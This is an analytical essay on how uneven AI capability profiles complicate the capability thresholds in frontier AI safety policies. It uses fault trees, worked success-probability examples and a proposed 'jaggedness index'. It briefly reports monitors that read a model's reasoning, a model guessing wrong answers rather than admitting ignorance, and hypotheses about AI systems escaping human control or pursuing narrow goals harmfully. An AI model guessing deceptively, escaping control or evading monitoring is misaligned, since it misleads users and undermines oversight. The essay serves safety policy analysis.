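# Uneven AI capabilities and the design of capability thresholds in frontier safety policies

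## Capability thresholds and why uneven models are a problem for them

A frontier safety policy states which dangerous abilities an AI developer watches for in its most advanced models, and what it will do once a model has them. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found three concerns in most of these policies: that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, that it could automate cyberattacks, and that it could automate AI research and so speed up everything else. Some developers also watch for models that could copy themselves onto other servers and earn the money to keep running, or manipulate people on a large scale.

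Most of the policies are based on if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguards Y in place". The capability threshold is the level of ability in the "if" part. The safeguards include filters on dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, and protection of its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could copy and run them.

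One such promise became relevant in August 2026. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. In the passages that METR reproduces, OpenAI promises not to release a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

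OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattack if it can, without human intervention, find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for a wide range of well-protected critical systems in actual use. (A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) A model also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. Based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert judgment, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It then introduced isolated testing environments, restricted network access, stronger protection of the weights, and monitors that read the model's written reasoning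 and can trigger a review of risky actions. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

In August, then, OpenAI acted without having shown that Astra had crossed the threshold. Ruling out a threshold means showing that a model is clearly below it, and failing to show this does not prove that the model is above it. A growing number of assessments establish neither. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Wide access to the evidence does not always resolve the uncertainty. In METR's *Review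 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers who had seen extensive unpublished data agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but still thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Developers usually describe the ability and the safeguards at some length but leave the test more open. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with planned safeguards in a table, but the company writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed one. METR notes that Microsoft keeps its thresholds qualitative for flexibility. xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, rely heavily on benchmark scores. An indicative threshold is a test score that a developer fixes in advance as a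 sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold.

Any score depends on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to get a model to perform as well as it can. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or giving it several attempts and keeping the best. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underrated its models. Still, a poor result can come from a weak model or a careless test, and testers cannot tell which from the score alone.

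### The spread of the policies

METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. It defined ascending "AI Safety Levels", each with its own required protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers that had published one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting a model's development.

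Companies revise their frontier safety policies often. Anthropic has issued nine versions in under three years, and several of the revisions added a threshold or redrew an existing one. It rewrote the policy completely in February 2026 and has revised it since, with the current version, 3.4, taking effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from 17 April 2026. OpenAI made its Astra decisions under version 2, from April 2025, which it is now replacing. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced the rewrite on 18 August because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023.

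These promises were voluntary at first, but according to GovAI, the policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI now keeps a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy the Californian and European requirements. Whether a model has reached a threshold can therefore matter to a regulator as well as to the company that set the threshold.

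### Uneven profiles

Capability thresholds would be fairly easy to apply if a model's abilities rose together. A person who can do calculus can nearly always do fractions, so an examiner who has tested calculus can skip fractions. If models were like that, a few tests would place a model on a scale, and the developer would only have to track its progress along that scale.

Anthropic's first policy relied on something close to this. It called for a safety buffer, a sixfold margin in scale between the point where test results would trigger an alarm and the threshold. A year later Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not yet predict such margins with confidence. The company thought this posed minimal risk for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. But abilities can improve smoothly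 on average even when there are large gaps between them, as there turned out to be.

Models with uneven capabilities are usually called "jagged", a term from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023). The paper reports an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, while others worked without it. On 18 tasks involved in inventing and marketing a new product, consultants with the model finished 12.2% more tasks, worked about a quarter faster and produced markedly better results. The experiment also included a business problem that looked about as hard but was chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly than those without. GPT-4 could do some tasks but not others that a professional would have considered similar,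 and many of the consultants could not tell which were beyond it.

An uneven profile is a pattern of abilities far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. This unevenness comes partly from how developers train models. In the later stages of training, they have a model attempt many problems and reward the attempts that succeed. This works best when a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code that can be tested. Nobody has an equally easy and reliable way to check whether a research plan is sensible.

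Capabilities are also uneven partly because models learn from whatever text happens to exist, and people have written far more about some things than about others of the same difficulty. In *Embers of Autoregression*, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely string of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same in both cases.

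These explanations fit the broad pattern, but nobody can use them to predict which step a given model will get wrong. Training improves models most on tasks that a program can grade, and these tasks are also the easiest to turn into tests. A developer that relies on automatically graded benchmarks for safety testing will therefore mostly see what its models do well. Their weaknesses are more likely to be in slow, messy work that only a person can judge. Anthropic takes some account of this in choosing what to measure. Its policy covers automated research in several fields, including energy and weapons development, but the company currently tests only for AI research, partly because that field "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths" and is easier to assess.

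Three years of progress have made AI models much more capable, but their abilities are still uneven. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its top level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Two months later, Epoch tested six recent models on tasks from its own daily work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it reported that none of them met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings.

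Epoch graded the work against its own standard, and another employer might have been less strict. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. But one comparison in the study does not depend on how strict the graders were, and it shows that two models with similar overall scores can have quite different capability profiles. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower when people graded the models' work by hand.

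The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported another kind of gap in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026). On its test of factual knowledge, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, when it could have declined to answer. The figure excludes every question the model got right, so it does not measure how much the model knows. But it does show that a model near the top of the rankings often gives a wrong answer when admitting ignorance would be more useful. These errors are a nuisance to someone trained to check the model's work, but they could ruin a novice's attempt at a long and delicate procedure.

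### One level, many abilities

A capability threshold marks one level of one ability, but a model has many abilities at different levels, and a harmful project draws on several of them. Each skill the project needs is a component ability. For example, an attacker who wants to shut down a power grid has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, get into the right network, stay unnoticed there and understand the grid's machinery. If a model is better than any human at finding flaws, very good at writing the code and hopeless at staying unnoticed, no single level describes its ability to carry out the attack.

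Defenders of the thresholds can reasonably reply that many of the policies describe outcomes rather than component skills. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat. On this view, the thresholds concern uplift, meaning how much more likely or faster someone succeeds with the model than without it, and uplift already reflects the model's strengths and weaknesses. This definition is sound but hard to test, because no developer can let a novice make a weapon to see whether it works. Developers instead measure parts of the project and draw conclusions about the whole. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, METR lists trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark of laboratory knowledge. Drawing a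 conclusion is easy if such results all agree, but if one is superhuman and another is poor, somebody has to decide what they mean together.

Whether an uneven model crosses a capability threshold depends on how the threshold is interpreted. On the weakest-link reading, a model crosses it only when it can manage every necessary step. On the strongest-link reading, it crosses as soon as one decisive ability is strong enough, because people or tools can supply the rest. The two readings differ in how they treat the bottleneck, the step that limits what the whole effort can achieve. If a model is useless at one step, it is still dangerous when any competent technician can do that step, but harmless when nobody else can.

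The published wording of capability thresholds supports both weakest-link and strongest-link readings. Google DeepMind, in a passage that METR quotes, defines its thresholds as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm. A model that lacks any one of those capabilities falls short, so this definition leans towards the weakest link. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons when it can "functionally substitute" for the rare specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing such weapons. This is a strongest-link idea, because what matters is whether the model removes the bottleneck. But Anthropic goes on to explain that a well-resourced team could, with the model, carry the work from designing an agent through validation and formulation to spreading it. A model that is brilliant at design but poor at formulation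 reaches the threshold if design was the scarce skill and the team can handle formulation unaided. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, so whether a model reaches the threshold depends partly on what those people can do without it, which no test of the model alone can measure.

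## How separate abilities combine into a danger

A team and an uneven model bring different strengths to a project, and their chance of finishing it depends on how the project's steps combine. Economists and engineers worked out the main possibilities long before anyone applied them to AI. The outcome can depend on the lowest ability, the highest, the average, or the product of the chances of success at each step.

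### Lowest, highest, average and product

Some of these rules come from the economics of public goods, such as national defence, which benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of such a good is the sum of what each person contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, which tends to happen when each person is responsible for one link of a chain and any broken link spoils the whole. Under the best-shot rule, the community gets as much as its largest contributor provides, which tends to happen when there is one overwhelmingly important prize and anybody's effort might win it.

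The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrated the rules with the defence of a city. If the strength of the wall depends on all the builders' work, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over the lowest part, only the minimum height counts. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter. Varian adds that many real systems mix these cases.

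The same rules apply to a model's scores on the skills that a project needs. The weakest-link rule takes the lowest score, and the strongest-link rule takes the highest. An average lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. Averaging is reasonable for a student's overall grade but mostly wrong for a weapons project, because even a brilliant design cannot make up for failed production.

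In a correction to the earlier paper, Hirshleifer (1985) described intermediate rules by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each one a weight. The result is the ordinary sum if every weight is one, and the weakest link if the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero. If the weights fall gradually, weak contributions count for more, but strong ones still count. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) calls such intermediate cases "weaker link" and "better shot".

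The minimum depends only on the worst step, but Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed a rule that counts every step. The name refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In Kremer's model, output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where each q is the share of the product's full value that one worker is expected to preserve. If any mistake makes the product worthless, q is the chance of doing the task correctly. Ten workers who each succeed 95% of the time will then make a sound product only about 60% of the time.

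Under Kremer's rule, an improvement at one task is worth more when the other tasks are likely to be done well, because the chances of success at each task are multiplied together. This matters for uneven models. It also explains why firms with excellent staff in every other position bid the most for an excellent worker in the last one. A firm also can't make up for low quality with quantity, for example by hiring two mediocre chefs in place of a good one.

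Engineers combine several rules in one diagram called a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back through the events that could cause it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has taught the method since the 1970s, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) sets out the material for its course. The main junctions in a fault tree are AND gates and OR gates. At an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the events below it happen. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the example of an electrical system with two fuel cells and a battery, which loses power only if all three fail. At an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough.

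In the attacker's version of the diagram, the top event is a successful attack. *Attack Trees*, by the security researcher Bruce Schneier (1999), uses a safe as an example. Burglars can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination, so these are alternatives under an OR gate. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, they must listen in and also get the owner to say it aloud, so these steps go under an AND gate. Schneier calculated the cost of an attack by adding up the steps at each AND gate and taking the cheapest option at each OR gate. If a model makes one necessary step free, the attackers still have to pay for the others. (Similar arithmetic limits how much AI can speed up research while some stages stay slow.) If a model makes an expensive alternative cheaper, the cost of the attack falls only if that alternative becomes the cheapest. Schneier's tree for an email encryption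 program showed that longer keys hardly mattered, because an attacker could more easily record what the victim typed.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies both gates to AI misuse. It multiplies the chances of the steps an attacker must complete and treats interchangeable routes as alternatives. For example, an intruder can get into a company's network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If these routes work with chances a and b, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). With chances of 30% and 40%, that is 58%. For biological weapons, the paper points out that acquiring the material and delivering it can each be done in several ways. An analyst who assigns one small probability to either stage and multiplies it through will underestimate the danger.

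### A project with five steps

Suppose that a project has five necessary steps. A person working alone succeeds at them with chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so the third step is the bottleneck. The product is 5.2%. An uneven model working alone has chances of 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, and finishes the project 0.5% of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

Now the person gets access to the model and relies on whichever of the two is better at each step. The chances become 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the project succeeds 52% of the time. Almost all of the gain comes from the third step, where the chance rises ninefold. The model's poor results on the first, fourth and last steps don't lower the project's chance of success, because the person does those steps.

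A smooth model with the same average would have a 0.48 chance of success at each step. Alone, it would succeed 2.5% of the time, about five times as often as the uneven model. But it could help the person only with the third step, and together they would succeed 25% of the time. The uneven model is therefore less dangerous than the smooth one when working alone, but more dangerous when this person uses it.

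| | Lowest | Average | Highest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 5.2% |
| Uneven model alone | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| Smooth model alone | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 2.5% |
| Person with uneven model | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.9 | 52% |
| Person with smooth model | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.9 | 25% |

When two models work alone and every step is necessary, a smooth model always beats an uneven one with the same average, because a product with a fixed average is largest when all its factors are equal. Whether the uneven model does better when working with a person depends on where its strengths lie. Rearranging its five scores as 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 leaves its average, its unevenness and its success rate alone unchanged, but makes it strong only where the person is already strong. Together they then succeed 5.2% of the time, no better than the person alone.

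Across all possible arrangements of those five scores, the pair succeeds 27% of the time on average, barely above the 25% they would get with the smooth model. But they succeed at least 47% of the time when one of the model's two high scores falls on the third step, and never more than 20% otherwise. Unevenness mainly makes the outcome harder to predict, and makes the model only slightly more dangerous on average. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a similar point about AI research in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), writing that the gains from combining people with uneven models depend on whether the models' strengths fall on real bottlenecks.

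### Trying again

A step with a 10% success rate is a bottleneck only if the number of attempts is small. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for an OR gate with n equally good routes. At 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 88%. If the person in the example can try the third step 20 times, the whole project succeeds 46% of the time without the model. Adding the uneven model raises this to 58%, a far smaller gain than the tenfold one above.

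This works only if failures are visible and easy to recover from. When they become visible also matters. Suppose the uneven model works alone and learns of a failure only at the end, so it has to start over. In 20 complete attempts, it has a 9% chance of succeeding at least once. If it can see each failure as it happens and repeat just that step, up to 20 times, its chance of success rises to 87%, even though its abilities are the same.

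Kremer considered production in which workers can catch mistakes along the way. In Rembrandt's workshop, one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure, and if the result was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. The most skilled workers belong at the end of such a process because a mistake there ruins all the earlier work. Similarly, a late step in a harmful project is hard to repeat if each failure uses up the product of all the earlier steps.

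Retrying is unusually easy in software, since a broken program often crashes at once and another attempt takes little effort. In a laboratory, a failed step can use up scarce material, and the failure may go unnoticed until much later. Attacking a live computer network is somewhere in between, because trying again takes little effort but a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

Tests on a simulated company network give some idea of how such chains work in practice. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a 32-step attack that AI agents had to carry out from start to finish. Two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Ten runs are too few for a firm comparison. A result of 2 in 10 is compatible with a true rate between 3% and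 56%, and Mythos Preview completed only 3 of 10 runs in an earlier evaluation. Even so, the average number of steps is a poor guide to how often a model finishes.

The results also improved by up to 59% when the computing budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), with no sign of levelling off. A bigger budget gives a model more room to notice a mistake and try something else, so a model that fails every run on one budget may succeed on a larger one.

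### How far to trust the arithmetic

In the five-step example, success at one step has no effect on the next, but real steps are often connected. Anterola and colleagues therefore define each step's probability on the condition that all earlier steps have succeeded, as NASA's handbook also recommends for AND gates. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact chance that every step succeeds. Testers get the wrong answer when they measure each skill separately and multiply the results as if they were unrelated. A team that has managed one difficult laboratory step probably has the practical skill for the next one too, so multiplying its separate success rates underestimates its ability.

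This error is limited because nobody can complete a chain more often than they complete its hardest step, however the steps are linked. The person working alone has a 5.2% chance if the steps are independent and at most 10%, their success rate on the hardest step, if the steps are perfectly linked. For the uneven model alone, the range is 0.5% to 10%. An evaluator who knows all five of the model's scores, but not how the steps are linked, could therefore be wrong by a factor of 20.

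The benefit of retries also depends on whether the attempts are independent. A 10% success rate might mean that everyone succeeds on one attempt in ten, or that one person in ten knows how to do the step and the other nine always fail. In the second case, making 20 attempts gives a person no better chance of success than making one. Models can also repeat the same misunderstanding on every attempt.

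Scoring each step as a success or a failure loses information. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the example of reconnaissance, in which attackers gather information about their target. Reconnaissance hardly ever fails, because an attacker always learns something, but the quality of what they learn affects their chances at later steps. A model that makes this information much more precise may therefore help the attack a lot without raising the score for reconnaissance.

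The assumption that needs the most caution is that the person always relies on the better of the two, which requires knowing when the model is right. If the person cannot tell and chooses at random at each step, the pair succeeds 6.3% of the time, hardly better than the person alone. The success rate rises to 21% if the person chooses correctly three times out of four, to 37% with nine correct choices out of ten, and to the full 52% only with perfect judgment. A person who follows the model at every step succeeds 0.5% of the time, the same as the model alone, and would have been ten times as likely to succeed without it.

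Morris and colleagues argue that users who see a model excel in one area may overestimate it in areas where it is weak, and so trust it too much. The consultants who did worse with GPT-4 on the problem chosen to be beyond its abilities fit this description. Even users who catch a model's mistakes spend hours correcting them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) allows for this "real-world friction" in its method for estimating success rates.

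If failures are easy to notice and recover from, the person and the model can both attempt each step, which then fails only if both fail. This raises their chance of success from 52% to 63%. The 52% estimate, which assumes that only the better of the two attempts each step, is therefore probably too low for projects whose intermediate results are easy to check, such as working code. It is too high when people cannot check the results until the end.

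### Tools, other models and later software

Software and other models, as well as people, can compensate for a model's weaknesses. If a ready-made program raises the uneven model's chance at the fourth step from 0.1 to 0.8, the model's success rate without human help rises from 0.5% to 3.9%. A second model can help more. Suppose another model has chances of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and finishes the project 2.9% of the time by itself. If each step goes to the model that is better at it, every chance is 0.9 and the two together succeed 59% of the time without a skilled person. A person or program still has to assign the steps correctly, but that may be much easier than doing them.

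This complicates a common kind of safety test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of industry practice from an association of AI developers, describes "bottleneck assessments". Experts identify the abilities that keep most people from causing severe harm. If testers show that a model lacks any of these abilities, the developer can conclude that the risk is low. This reasoning is sound as long as nothing else supplies the missing ability.

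The Forum acknowledges that the argument can fail. Testers usually examine one model at a time, so they may miss the danger from combining two models with opposite strengths. A model that fails with today's tools may pass with next year's. The experts may also have picked the wrong bottleneck, so a model that fails the test could still help an attacker in ways that nobody examined. The Forum suggests leaving a margin for better techniques, or treating a test result as valid only for a limited time.

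An expiry date is less useful once a developer has published a model's weights. As Anterola and colleagues note, unrestricted access lets people copy the model, train it further, remove its safety features and build it into automated tools. If the developer tests the model again a year later and finds that new software compensates for one of its weaknesses, it cannot take back the copies. A weakness in such a model is therefore reassuring only if it will remain hard to compensate for as long as people keep using the model.

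### Which reading fits which threat

The weakest-link and strongest-link readings can use the same calculation. For each necessary step, an evaluator finds the highest chance of success that any available person, model or tool offers, then multiplies these chances together. The available people, models and tools differ between the threats.

The weakest-link reading fits a model acting alone, because its own weakest step limits what it can do. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack describes such a case when it refers to exploits built without human intervention. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system might depend on people to bridge its gaps and would therefore "arguably" be less likely to escape human control than a smooth one, but they present this as a hypothesis that still needs evidence. In the five-step example, the uneven model also does worse, at 0.5% against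 2.5% for the smooth one, but this disadvantage disappears if it can easily retry its weak steps or pass them to another program. To rule out danger from a model acting alone, a developer should look for a necessary step that the model cannot do, keep retrying or delegate.

The strongest-link reading applies to skilled teams, except that the danger depends on the model's ability at the team's bottleneck, which may not be the model's greatest strength. The rearranged model above, for example, was excellent at two steps and added nothing. If a model is strong at the bottleneck, its failures elsewhere offer almost no protection, and a low average offers none. As Kremer's point about complementary skills implies, improving the bottleneck has such a large effect because the team already does everything else well. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons fits this case because it concerns teams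 that already have expert backing.

A novice lacks several abilities, any of which can block success, so the model has to cover them all. The weakest-link reading therefore applies again, but only to the steps that the novice cannot do. A novice with a 0.3 chance of success at every step succeeds alone 0.24% of the time. With the uneven model and perfect judgment about when to trust it, the novice succeeds 2.2% of the time, compared with 2.5% with the smooth model. This reverses the ranking from the earlier example. Novices are also the people least likely to have perfect judgment, and one who tosses a coin between their own answer and the uneven model's succeeds only about 0.5% of the time.

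The uneven model's uplift is nearly the same for both users as a ratio, ninefold for the novice with perfect judgment and tenfold for the competent person. In percentage points, however, the novice gains about 2 and the competent person 47. A threshold defined only as "significant" uplift does not specify which measure to use.

The number of people who might try also matters. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm from each success. On the figures above, about 24 novices with perfect judgment would add as many expected successes as one competent person. In their illustrative estimate for cybercrime, roughly 73% of the added harm comes from the two least skilled groups of attackers, although they say this share follows from how they set up the model and is not an independent finding. Small gains for many novices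 can therefore add more expected harm than large gains for a few experts, unless the experts can do far more damage when they succeed.

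## Google DeepMind's proposal to measure unevenness

Applying this arithmetic to a real model requires scores for its separate abilities on a common scale, which benchmarks rarely provide. A model may solve 13 of 15 problems on one test and 41% of the puzzles on another, but neither figure shows how far the model is ahead of or behind people. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues proposed putting such results on a single human scale to form a "jaggedness profile", and summarising the profile in one number, the "jaggedness index". They present the proposal as their own opinion, not Google DeepMind's policy.

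### Choosing the abilities

A profile starts with a list of abilities, and Morris and colleagues describe three ways to draw one up. A cognitive list uses categories from psychology, such as reasoning, memory and world knowledge. It needs only ten to twenty entries, but it may leave out skills that people lack. Researchers would also have to show that a model that scores high on reasoning does well at practical work that requires it.

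A list of practical skills, such as writing, coding and mathematics, is easier to interpret, and many benchmarks already test such skills. But such a list is hard to keep short. One American catalogue of occupations has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. A list of deployed impacts records what people and companies use models for. This information interests policymakers, but it is available only after people have used a model.

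Practical skills are the most promising thing to measure for capability thresholds. Developers have to decide on safeguards before release, when there are no records of public use to draw on, and a list of cognitive abilities doesn't include growing a virus or exploiting a software flaw.

### From test scores to one number

The evaluator then compares each result with the performance of either a representative sample of adults or a group of experts. To get a z-score, the evaluator subtracts the human average from the model's result and divides by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. A z-score of +1 puts the model ahead of about 84% of people, if human scores follow a bell curve. Because each task has its own human average, a model with the usual human strengths and weaknesses counts as smooth.

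Some z-scores would be enormous, or infinite if nobody in the sample can do the task at all. Morris and colleagues therefore clip them at a limit C, for example 3:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the model's result on task i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the human average and standard deviation. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their average:

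J = √[(1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

J is zero if the model is equally far above or below people at everything. It reaches its maximum, C, if half the scores are at the upper limit and half at the lower.

The paper's worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
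|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = +1.99) | 14.25 (z = +2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = +0.47) |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores, which gives 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, both older models. Morris and colleagues use the two tasks only as an illustration and do not endorse these benchmarks.

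### Spikes and the general floor

Under frontier safety policies, developers look for spikes, meaning unusually high abilities in particular dangerous fields. Morris and colleagues argue that developers should also track a model's floor, its general level of ability across many tasks. A biological attack or a complex cyberattack requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a rising floor may mean a model is becoming able to carry out the whole attack. They also expect new spikes to appear more often in models with a higher floor.

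Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with a very low floor is unlikely to affect safety much, even if it has substantial strengths, because it needs some minimum of memory or planning. Their argument about complex plans is convincing for models that act alone or help novices, but weaker for models that help teams of specialists, who can do the remembering and planning themselves.

Whether the floor can predict spikes depends on how closely abilities rise together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated models like people taking a set of intelligence tests and looked for a single factor behind their scores. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained for long reasoning arrived. The samples had only eight and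 four models, so the drop could easily be chance. A study of 591 models that Krakauer cites found that one factor explained 66% of the variation. Part of any such correlation arises because newer models are better at everything.

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.76 between models' scores for general and scientific creativity, which means the general score accounts for a little over half of the variation in the scientific one. A rise in general capability is therefore a good reason to test sooner for dangerous spikes in specific capabilities, but low general capability is poor evidence that there are none.

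Morris and colleagues accept that developers who tracked only the floor could be surprised. For example, a sudden improvement in models' ability to find software flaws could put power grids or banks at risk before anyone had strengthened their defences. Comparing profiles across model generations would show which spikes are growing fastest and where defenders need to prepare.

They are less certain about the effect of unevenness itself. A very uneven system, with a high J, may be less likely to escape human control, but it may also have what they call the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. Such a system has superhuman ability in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use it safely, so it might cause accidents by pursuing a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences.

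### Would the index work as a trigger?

Morris and colleagues do not propose a threshold for J, although they think large changes in it may give early warning of safety problems. Their example shows why J would make a poor indicative threshold. Gemini 3 Pro was better than its predecessor at both tasks, yet J fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because visual reasoning improved more than mathematics. A threshold triggered by a rise in J would have missed this improvement, and one triggered by a fall would also respond to a model that only got worse at its best skill. The lowest z-score, which rose from −1.02 to +0.47, and the average, which rose from 0.49 to 1.38, would both have given better warning. J is also zero for a model that is equally superhuman at everything, which a safety policy should surely catch.

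Clipping hides differences between scores above the limit. Suppose a model matches the average person at nine tasks and is three standard deviations above average at the tenth, writing cyberattacks. Its J is 0.9. If the next version is ten standard deviations above average at cyberattacks, J is still 0.9, but without clipping it would rise to 3. Morris and colleagues call the limit somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance. That would make the limit easier to interpret, but J would still not reflect differences between superhuman scores.

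J also gives every task the same weight and ignores the direction of a gap. A model that is average at nine tasks and terrible at the tenth has a J of 0.9 as well. On a list of 100 tasks, a single spike at the limit produces a J of only 0.3. A developer could raise or lower the index by splitting one skill into several tasks or merging several into one.

The tests' maximum scores also affect J. Using the human figures above, full marks would give a z-score of +2.50 on AIME and +1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A model with perfect results on both would still have a J of 0.47, which would reflect the difficulty of the tests rather than any weakness in the model.

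The human baselines also differ, since the mathematics one comes from experts (contest entrants) and the visual one from a more general sample. If ordinary adults averaged 1 out of 15 on AIME with a standard deviation of 1.5 (both figures are invented), both Gemini models would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their J would rise by at least a third, to 2.01 and 1.26.

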